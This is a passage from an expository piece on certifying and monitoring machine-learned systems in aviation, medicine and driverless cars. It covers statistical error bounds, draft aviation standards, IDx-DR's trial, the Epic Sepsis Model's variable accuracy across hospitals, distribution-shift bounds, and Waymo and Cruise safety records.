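The bound has to allow for everything the network could have memorised, whether or not it did. For large networks, *d* is typically at least comparable to the number of parameters. For a fairly small network with *d* equal to one million, trained on one million images, the square root is about 3.7. The bound then guarantees only that the error rate is at most 370 percentage points above the training error, which is true of any error rate. To shrink the square-root term to one percentage point, the developer would need more than a trillion independent images.

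The other kind of bound uses a separate test set of *m* cases:

*E*(new) ≤ *E*(test) + √[ln(1/*δ*)/(2*m*)]

The size of the network makes no difference here because the network did not learn from the test cases. With 30,000 cases, the margin is 0.7 percentage points, which is far better but still 70 times the one-in-10,000 target. Reaching the target would take about 150 million cases with this formula but only 30,000 with the rule of three, because the rule uses the fact that the test produced no errors.

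Even this stronger result depends on how the developer used the test set. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on it can invalidate the guarantee. If a developer tries 100 models and keeps one that made no errors, the rule's 3/*n* becomes about 7.6/*n*, so a clean record on 30,000 approaches supports an upper bound of only about one failure in 4,000. These figures hold only if conditions in service match those in the test.

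### The ceiling at assurance level C

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August presentation to the FAA, describes the seventh draft of the standard. The draft covers only supervised models, which learn from labelled examples, and only those that stop learning before they enter service. The highest assurance level it covers is C, which corresponds to major failures, so developers cannot use it for a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

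The Daedalean camera would normally fall outside these limits, because a component that can contribute to hazardous failures requires level B. The landing camera that Durand and colleagues analysed would fall within them, because they treated a missed runway as a major failure. Whether a similar camera qualifies therefore depends on how the rest of the aircraft uses its output.

The committee presents the ceiling as a precaution against the uncertainties of a new technology. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee's members, who include regulators, had not agreed on any guidance for levels A and B. EASA's initial policy has the same ceiling, because the industry has little in-service experience with machine learning and no accepted way to assure it at those levels. EASA will not lower the required level just because the network is a small part of a larger system. But it expects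 to revisit the restriction as methods improve, which makes the ceiling a capability-based limit.

The ceiling also falls roughly where direct testing stops being practical. For a major failure, the allowed rate is about one in 100,000 flight hours, so a developer would need 300,000 failure-free hours to support it. A hundred units running continuously could log those hours in about four months. For a hazardous failure, the same hundred units would need 34 years.

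The committee planned to publish the standard in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first SAE ballot. But the annual report that EUROCAE (2026) published that month still listed it as under development, and EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, gives a target of 31 December 2026. The ceiling is therefore still only a draft provision. The committee intends a second edition to cover more techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards.

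### EASA's proposals and the FAA's case-by-case approach

EASA published its first proposed AI regulations, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics for levels 1 and 2. Aviacionaldia's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that it includes unsupervised learning, in which a model finds patterns in unlabelled data, so its scope is wider than that of the draft standard. The proposal shares the draft standard's main restrictions. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA explains that it would initially limit how critical an AI system's function can be and would not allow safety-related systems to keep learning in service.

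The public comment period ended in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. Meanwhile, EASA handles early applications through special conditions written for each project. It also worries that the SAE and EUROCAE standard will arrive too late to support its regulations.

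EASA's guidance on more autonomous systems is at an earlier stage. In June 2026, it released a draft concept paper (EASA, 2026) that extends its guidance to level 3, including operations in which the human user is remote or absent. The draft also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which works from explicit rules and knowledge. EASA took comments until 12 August. A concept paper is guidance and does not authorise anyone to fly such a system.

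The FAA started with individual projects and plans to standardise later. In its 2024 roadmap, it favours existing certification processes, models that do not change after deployment, and functions of low criticality. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one early case, a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. The network recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow it. Because a bad recommendation would have only minor effects, the function is at level D. Collins documented the network's ODD, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The network still had to meet the same safety requirements as conventional software.

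### Certifying the process or the result

The FAA's more basic concern is that the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the model they deploy. A company could document its data, training and reviews perfectly and still produce a poor network. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for the finished model and show that it meets them. These would cover its accuracy, expected error, statistical confidence and sensitivity to small input changes, as well as how completely the data span the valid inputs and how the model behaves inside and outside its ODD.

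The committee replies that its approach is already "performance-based", because the safety of a machine-learned function depends on meeting thresholds for performance and error. These thresholds come from system-level requirements, and a model that fails them does not qualify. EASA's process also requires tests of the final version on the hardware that will run it.

How much a test result proves also depends on how it was produced. A run of 30,000 approaches without an error is much weaker evidence if the developers tried 100 models on the same test set, and weaker still if the images came from a few familiar airports. An examiner who saw only the finished network and its score could not detect either problem.

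The FAA's concern is still reasonable, because a good process cannot replace a measured result. Regulators also approve conventional flight software largely on the basis of its development process, but decades of service support that practice, and machine learning in aircraft has no comparable record. At levels C and D, regulators can reasonably require both a sound process and a measured error rate. At levels A and B, the required rates are too low to test directly, so approval would have to rest mainly on the process or on other safeguards around the network.

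## An eye-disease test, a sepsis alert and the problem of new hospitals

Aviation regulators are still drafting rules for trained models, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been authorising them as medical devices for years. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorised since 1995. Medicine therefore has a record, which aviation lacks, of how trained models perform outside the laboratory. That record includes two contrasting systems. IDx-DR detects eye disease in people with diabetes, and its maker specified exactly which patients and which camera it is for. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff of sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection, and its accuracy has varied widely between hospitals.

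### IDx-DR's indications for use

Diabetic retinopathy damages the blood vessels of the retina and can lead to blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of US patients with diabetes have the recommended eye examinations. IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, lets an ordinary clinic do the screening. A staff member photographs both retinas, and the software gives one of three results: more than mild retinopathy (see an eye specialist), no more than mild retinopathy (come back in 12 months), or images too poor to read. No clinician has to look at the images. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine.

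A mistake by IDx-DR can cost a patient's sight but is unlikely to cost a life. The system is still a good example because few AI models have such an explicit operating envelope. For a medical device, most of the envelope appears in the "indications for use" and the warnings on the label. The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, includes these limits:

| Condition | Limit |
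|---|---|
| Patients | Adults with diagnosed diabetes, no visual symptoms and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy |
| Disease | More than mild diabetic retinopathy, including swelling of the central retina |
| Camera | Topcon NW400 only |
| Images | Two sharp colour photographs of each retina |
| Excluded uses | Detecting glaucoma or any other eye disease; screening for diabetes itself |

IDx-DR can also detect one limit of this envelope, poor image quality, using a separate algorithm that checks the photographs within seconds. If it rejects three attempts, the operator widens the patient's pupils with eye drops and tries up to three more times. If the images are still unreadable, the software gives no diagnosis and the clinic refers the patient to a specialist. Staff have to ask about the other limits, such as a diagnosis years ago or complaints of blurred vision, because the software cannot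 detect them from a photograph.

### What the trial showed

In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (2018), Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care practices. They excluded anyone with persistent vision loss, blurred vision or floaters, and anyone who had already had laser treatment, injections or surgery on the retina. Partway through, they began seeking out patients with high blood sugar so that the trial would include enough cases of disease. Existing clinic staff who had never photographed an eye operated the cameras after four hours of training. IDx, which makes the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software beforehand and kept the results from IDx until the end.

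The researchers needed a reliable diagnosis for each patient to check the software against. Professional photographers took wider, three-dimensional pictures of the same eyes and scans that measured the thickness of the retina. Three expert readers in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results.

The software detected 173 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The trial's main analysis put sensitivity (the share of diseased patients the test detects) at 87.2%, against a preset target of 85%. Specificity (the share of patients without the disease whom the test clears) was 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Images from 33 of 852 patients, or 3.9%, remained unreadable. Ten of those 33 had the disease, which is a good reason to refer such patients instead of sending them home.

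The targets were less demanding than they look, because the trial formally had to rule out only a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%, which it did. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%. IDx-DR missed about 13% of patients with the disease, and a miss rate of 18% would still fit the data. The researchers found no significant difference between clinics, but each clinic had only about 20 patients with the disease, too few to detect anything but a large difference.

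The FDA accepted a 13% miss rate because retinopathy progresses slowly, so next year's screening offers another chance to find it. The same rate would probably be unacceptable for a condition that can kill overnight. The software also detected every patient whose retinopathy had reached the more advanced grades. The alternative, direct examination by an ophthalmologist, was less sensitive, with averages of 33%, 34% and 73% in three earlier studies that used the same grading standard.

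An almost identical version of the software had achieved 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, so the miss rate was about four times higher in real clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues suggest several reasons: novices took the clinic photographs, the expert readers could see more than twice as much of the retina as the software could, and the patients were less carefully selected than those in the laboratory data.

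### Planning a model's updates in advance

The trial's results apply to one version of the software with one camera. In 2022, the maker, by then called Digital Diagnostics, replaced the algorithm that checks image quality, and the FDA reviewed the change as a new submission. According to the summary in Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*, the company tested the new version on stored images from the original trial. Sensitivity and specificity hardly changed, and the share of patients with readable images fell from 96.4% to 95.2%. Reusing old images is easy, but the evidence weakens if a company keeps testing versions on the same patients. A new handheld camera, which takes one image of each eye and captures less of the retina, required more evidence, so the company enrolled new patients at eight clinics in 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

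A developer who expects to update a model frequently can now ask for permission in advance. In 2022, Congress added "predetermined change control plans" to the law on medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the listed changes without another submission if it follows the plan.

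*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes an update made this way to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. The plan is, in effect, an operating envelope for changes to the model. The new version had to meet the same targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The developers could not test it on any patient whose data they had used to train it, and they had to show that it did no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients.

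Only 43 of the 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one of these plans, according to Eglovitch (2026) in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. A plan also covers only changes that the developer can foresee, and developers of innovative systems often cannot predict what they will need to change. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* raises this objection to a proposal to introduce such plans in the European Union.

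The FDA first issued final guidance on the plans in December 2024, as Eglovitch notes, and published the current version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding. In August 2026, an international forum of regulators completed a document on how other countries could adopt such plans, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices throughout their lives is still a draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, lists finalising it among the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year, along with drafting advice on generative AI.

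### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Prompt treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a model that calculates a risk score from a patient's record every 15 minutes. The software is decision support, because it alerts staff when the score crosses a threshold and they decide what to do. Hundreds of hospitals installed it.

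In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of Epic's sepsis model, meaning they tested it on patients from outside the data used to build it. They examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, or about 7%. Their main measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

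The researchers also evaluated an alert threshold of 6, which was within the range Epic recommended. The model would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 843 of those involved sepsis. It would have missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, so its sensitivity was 33%. Doctors were already treating many of the cases it did catch. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly.

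Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning that a hospital should do before using the model, and had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model would also have missed more cases of sepsis. The AUROC would have stayed the same, because it summarises performance across all thresholds. Epic's point about tuning is stronger, but it also means that a hospital could not rely on Epic's published accuracy until it had done its own tuning.

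Part of the gap may have come from how Epic built and tested the model. The original version included antibiotic orders among its inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by detecting that suspicion without giving an earlier warning. Results at other hospitals varied too. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the original model's AUROC in external tests ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range.

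### The revised model at four health systems

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past records. In February 2025, Epic told researchers that the new version's AUROC was 0.83 to 0.86 at three test sites. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the original.

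Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had adjusted it locally. For each system, they found the threshold at which the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Sepsis rate | Cases starting in the emergency department | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
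|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 5.9% | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 7.1% | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.7% | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 2.2% | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the original at every site, and at three of the four it performed in line with or above Epic's own figures. But the right threshold varied widely between sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and the screen would not have shown that the threshold was wrong.

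The table counts each hospital visit once, and the results look much worse when each alert is counted separately. If staff treat every score above the threshold as a prediction of sepsis within the next 12 hours, they have to check between 21 and 35 alerts to find one true case. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces interruptions but does not make the alerts more accurate.

Even these figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if a doctor had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to place those orders, which would make the alert look correct. Sepsis rates did not change noticeably after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. The study was also not designed to test whether the model saves lives.

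Epic's sepsis model had no FDA authorisation limiting where hospitals could use it, unlike IDx-DR, whose indications for use set such limits. In May 2026, the company Bayesian Health announced the first FDA clearance of any continuous AI sepsis monitor, as reported in Health IT Outcomes' *Bayesian Health Receives First-Ever FDA Clearance For Continuous AI Sepsis Monitoring*. By then, hospitals had been using Epic's model for eight years.

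### Three ways a new hospital can differ

The four health systems illustrate the main kinds of distribution shift. The simplest is a different mix of patients, which statisticians call covariate shift. Michigan's and Oregon's data came from large referral hospitals, which treat more complicated cases. More of their patients developed sepsis after admission, when it is harder to predict. A model can be just as accurate for each type of patient at a new hospital and still do worse overall because more of the patients there are hard to predict.

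A difference in disease rate between hospitals, or label shift, changes the proportion of alerts that are correct. In Oregon, the model caught 60% of sepsis cases and wrongly flagged about 12% of other patients. After some exclusions, 6.4% of the patients in the analysis had sepsis, so in every 1,000 patients the model flagged about 38 with sepsis and 112 without. About one flagged patient in four had sepsis. If a hospital with MetroHealth's rate of 1.8% used a model with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate, the model would flag about 11 patients with sepsis and 118 without in every 1,000. Only about one flagged patient in 12 would have sepsis, so staff would have much more reason to ignore the alerts, even though the model would be no worse at recognising the disease.

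Recording habits can do more damage, because they can change what the data mean. In an invented example, doctors at one hospital order a certain blood test only when they suspect sepsis, while another hospital runs it on everyone at admission. A model trained at the first hospital may learn to treat the presence of the test as a warning sign, but at the second hospital every patient has the test, so its presence doesn't help identify sepsis. Researchers use the term "concept shift" for a change in the relationship between the data and the right answer.

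Recording habits also affect which patients the model can score. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour of a visit unless basic blood count results are available. Hospitals differ in how quickly they run that test. As a result, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 10% of sepsis cases at Emory and 30% at Michigan, because those patients had sepsis before the model could give a usable score.

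### How much worse a model can get

Mathematics can put a limit on the damage. Treat each case as a patient's record together with the right answer for that patient. Let *P* be the distribution of cases at the old hospital and *Q* the distribution at the new one. The total variation distance between them is

TV(*P*, *Q*) = the maximum, over every set of cases *A*, of |*P*(*A*) − *Q*(*A*)|

where *P*(*A*) and *Q*(*A*) are the shares of each hospital's cases that belong to *A*. The distance is 0 if the hospitals have identical cases and 1 if they have none in common. One possible choice of *A* is the set of cases that the model gets wrong. Its share cannot differ between the hospitals by more than the maximum, and so

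*E*(new) ≤ *E*(old) + TV(*P*, *Q*)

where *E*(old) and *E*(new) are the model's error rates at the two hospitals.

Suppose the model's error rate is 5% at the old hospital and the distance is 0.2, so 20 of every 100 patients at the new hospital are different. In the worst case, these 20 replace patients the model would have got right, and it gets all of them wrong. The error rate then rises to 25%. If the model handles the 20 new patients as well as the old ones, the error rate stays at 5%, which is also within the bound.

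To use the bound, a hospital would have to know the distance, which depends on both the records and the right answers. Even the part that depends only on the records is hard to measure. One approach is to train a second model to predict which hospital a record came from. If the distance between the two sets of records is 0.2, and the test uses equal numbers from each, the best possible model is right 60% of the time. So if a model reaches 60%, the distance is at least 0.2. But a better model might reach 80%, which would mean a distance of at least 0.6. The test therefore can't provide the upper limit on the distance that a safety claim needs.

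Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a more practical bound in 2010, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It separates what a hospital can estimate from records alone from what it cannot. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers,

*E*(new) ≤ *E*(old) + *D* + *λ*

- *E*(old) and *E*(new) are the model's error rates at the old and new hospitals, as before.
- *D* measures how different the records look to models of this type. Take any two such models and find how often they disagree with each other at each hospital. *D* is the largest gap between the two hospitals' disagreement rates that any pair of models produces.
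- *λ* measures whether one model could work at both hospitals. For each model of this type, add its error rate at the old hospital to its error rate at the new one. *λ* is the smallest total that any of them achieves.

The proof takes only a few steps. Let *m* be the model that achieves the smallest total.

1. Whenever the hospital's model is wrong about a patient at the new hospital, either *m* is wrong too or the two models disagree. So *E*(new) is at most *m*'s error rate there plus the rate of disagreement there.
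2. By the definition of *D*, the rate of disagreement at the new hospital is at most the rate at the old hospital plus *D*.
3. At the old hospital, the two models disagree only when one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement there is therefore at most *E*(old) plus *m*'s error rate there.
4. Adding these together gives *E*(old) + *D* plus *m*'s error rates at both hospitals, and those two error rates add up to *λ*.

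The hospital can estimate *D* from unlabelled records, at least for fairly simple types of model, because checking whether two models disagree does not require knowing the right answer. It cannot work out *λ* without labelled cases of its own, though developers often assume that *λ* is small. If the error rate at the old hospital is 5%, *D* is 0.2 and *λ* is zero, the bound is 25%.

An extreme case shows how much that assumption matters. Suppose the records at the two hospitals look exactly alike, so *D* is zero, but the right answers for 30% of them are opposite at the two hospitals. Any model that is right about such a record at one hospital is wrong about it at the other, so *λ* is at least 0.3. A model with a 5% error rate at the old hospital would be wrong about between 25% and 35% of patients at the new one, even though a comparison of the records would find no difference.

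### What local checks can detect, and how late

A hospital can avoid relying on these bounds through local validation, which means measuring the error rate on its own patients. Ideally, it runs the model without showing anyone the alerts and later compares the scores with what happened to each patient. Local validation works for every kind of shift, including concept shift, because it uses labelled cases from the new site.

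Its main limitation is that it needs many cases. To estimate a sensitivity of about 60% to within five percentage points, a hospital needs around 370 patients with sepsis. Michigan had 1,345 in the four months of its study, so it could collect 370 in about five weeks. A small hospital with one case a week would need about seven years. It could pool data with other hospitals, but then it would again have to assume that they resemble it.

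Validation also covers only the period in which it took place. Patients, equipment and habits change afterwards, so the hospital has to keep watching for drift, which is distribution shift over time. Staff can spot some signs within days by tracking how many patients trigger alerts, how the scores are distributed and how often test results are missing. A sudden jump in missing blood counts, for example, might mean that the laboratory has changed its software. But these checks track only the records, so they can miss a change in what the records mean. They can also raise false alarms over harmless changes, such as a busy flu season.

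A fall in accuracy takes longer to detect. If the model's sensitivity dropped from 60% to 50%, a hospital would need about 190 sepsis cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop with a standard statistical test. At one case a day, that would take more than six months, and in that time the model would miss about 19 patients it would previously have caught. Smaller drops take much longer to detect, because halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

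Wong and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if they received antibiotics. If the model gives no alert and the doctors also overlook the infection, the hospital's records will not show a failure, so some missed cases may never be counted.

National reporting does not fill this gap. *AEGIS*, a 2026 proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that manufacturers do not have to report a gradual decline in accuracy, so the FDA's adverse event database cannot capture it. In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in use. Congress has also told the agency to assess whether it needs new legal powers to monitor them.

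A clinic using IDx-DR soon learns about false alarms, because an eye specialist examines the patients the software flags. Patients with a negative result don't return for 12 months, so if the software began to miss more disease, the clinic might see no sign of it until then.

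## Driverless cars and their operating limits

Driverless taxis have an unusually detailed safety record because they drive millions of miles a week in cities where the police have long recorded how often human drivers crash. Crashes are also obvious at once, whereas a missed case of eye disease may stay hidden for a year. Most of the record comes from Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project.

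### Stating the limits and detecting an exit

SAE International's definition of an operational design domain (ODD) for cars includes limits on environment, geography and time of day, and on the traffic or road features that must be present or absent (quoted in Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025, *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*).

In June 2022, California regulators gave Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, a permit to charge passengers for rides on selected San Francisco streets, at up to 30 mph, between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The permit did not allow rides in heavy rain, heavy fog, heavy smoke, hail, sleet or snow.

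Software needs numbers for words such as "heavy". Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance define them for a research car that parks itself. Heavy rain starts at 0.77 cm an hour, and the densest of five grades of fog cuts visibility below 60 metres. They also refined the limits with an algorithm that learns if-then rules from simulated drives. In certain light and visibility, one rule excludes speeds above about 44 km/h, but the next allows speeds above about 57 km/h if the rain is below a certain rate. A car is unlikely to be safer at 60 km/h than at 50, so these rules probably reflect which drives happened to be in the sample. Engineers would need to review all the rules the algorithm produces.

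Some exits from a car's operational design domain (ODD) are easy to detect. Software can compare the car's position with a map of the service area, and staff can suspend the service when a storm is forecast. Sudden fog is harder, because the car has to detect that its sensors and neural networks are becoming unreliable. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a runtime monitor that combines live readings of light, weather and speed with evidence about the model's training and testing. The monitor estimates how likely the car is to detect obstacles correctly, and how uncertain that estimate is.

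A driverless car that leaves its operating limits has nobody at the wheel to take over, so it must reach a "minimal risk condition", usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane. Stopping isn't always safe, since a stationary car can block an ambulance or be hit from behind. The car can also request help from people, such as Waymo's remote assistants, who give the software extra information about confusing scenes.

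### RAND's 275 million miles

In 2016, the research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. It used the 2013 US rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, based on 32,719 road deaths over nearly 3 trillion miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no higher. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports the same figure. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

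A driverless fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet exactly as safe as they are would have only a 5% chance of causing none. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. Injuries are far more common, at 77 reported per 100 million miles, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show, with the same confidence, that the fleet's injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

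*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, objected that RAND's reasoning ignored everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car goes on the road, so it is more realistic to ask how much the miles add to their existing confidence. The message also conceded that strong claims remain hard to prove, and that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on confidence before it. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about software in 1993.

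### What Waymo's record shows

Waymo has now driven about the 275 million miles that RAND's calculation requires. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives Waymo's total without a human driver as 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, and Waymo reports 271.3 million by the end of June 2026. At that pace of nearly 17 million miles a month, it would have passed 275 million in July.

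However, the miles included a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another vehicle. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but RAND's human baseline includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this death too.

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counted 4,895 human drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, excluding freeways, in the areas where Waymo operated. As a rough benchmark, human drivers at that rate would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's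 cars had been involved in two, the result would still be inconclusive, because a fleet only as safe as human drivers would have a 6% chance of being involved in two or fewer.

The evidence is much stronger for less severe outcomes:

| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
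| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals only in charts, so the table gives exact Poisson intervals, a standard choice for counts, calculated from the crash numbers that Waymo's figures imply. The calculation treats the human crash rate as exactly known. The last row has the widest interval because it is based on about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected for human drivers.

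The human baseline comes from police reports and traffic data for the counties where Waymo operates. It excludes freeways and gives more weight to the areas where Waymo's cars drive most. About 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. The baseline counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. The average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so comparing Waymo's crashed vehicles with a count of human crashes would make Waymo's crash rate relative to human drivers look nearly twice as high as it is.

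Waymo's advantage over human drivers varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did. Other drivers also rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often, although that difference could be due to chance.

### Objections to the comparison

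The IIHS study is a useful check because it used a different method. The researchers read 736 crash reports that companies had filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. This left 64 crashes over Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Only three crashes involved cyclists, too few to show whether Waymo was better or worse than human drivers in such crashes.

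The two studies differ most over San Francisco. Waymo puts the human rate of injury crashes there at 6.71 per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues puts it at 1.27. Waymo's figure includes unreported crashes and weights busy streets more heavily, whereas the IIHS figure is an average over the whole urban area. Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the city, and the IIHS data imply 76% fewer. For crashes of all severities, the IIHS found only 35% fewer. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests this smaller reduction may reflect inconsistencies in judging which crashes people would report to the police. Both studies found Waymo safer, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison.

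Streetsblog also considers the standard set by human drivers far too low. Teoh and colleagues say that beating human drivers does not make a service "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive. A study by the reinsurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, also compared Waymo with drivers of recent cars, a somewhat stricter standard. In 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92% fewer than drivers in general.

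Waymo's injury figures are also lower because many of its cars are empty, which leaves fewer people to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo drives nearly half its miles without a passenger, and that nearly half the Waymo cars in the IIHS's 64 crashes were empty. But Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by about the same proportion as injury crashes.

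Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on city roads mapped in advance. The cities in Waymo's comparison get almost no snow, and the company has driven few miles on freeways. The record therefore supports claims only about this operating envelope, and extending the service to snowy cities or more freeways would require new evidence.

Hawkins reports in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates call the data incomplete. Crash rates do leave out dangerous or disruptive driving that doesn't cause a crash.

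### Three failures at the edge

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. According to Cruise's recall filing with NHTSA, the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which pulling out of traffic would normally be sensible. Teoh and colleagues write that the dragging probably injured her further.

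The street, hour and weather were all inside Cruise's ODD, which regulators had widened by then. Cruise had not foreseen a person being trapped under the car after a crash. The fallback itself caused harm because it relied on the same mistaken picture of the scene that made it necessary. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for initially leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service later that year.

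Waymo's cars have had trouble stopping for school buses, which every driving test covers. US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta. The Austin school district then reported 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. Five of them happened in November, after Waymo had said it was updating the software. Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 cars in December. The district reported further violations, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry.

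Waymo's operational design domain (ODD) included stopped school buses, and the company had foreseen them, but its tests had not covered enough of the ways a car can encounter one. The violations that followed the first fix suggest that Waymo also lacked a good test of whether the fix worked. Its crash statistics would include a car passing a stopped school bus only if the car hit something.

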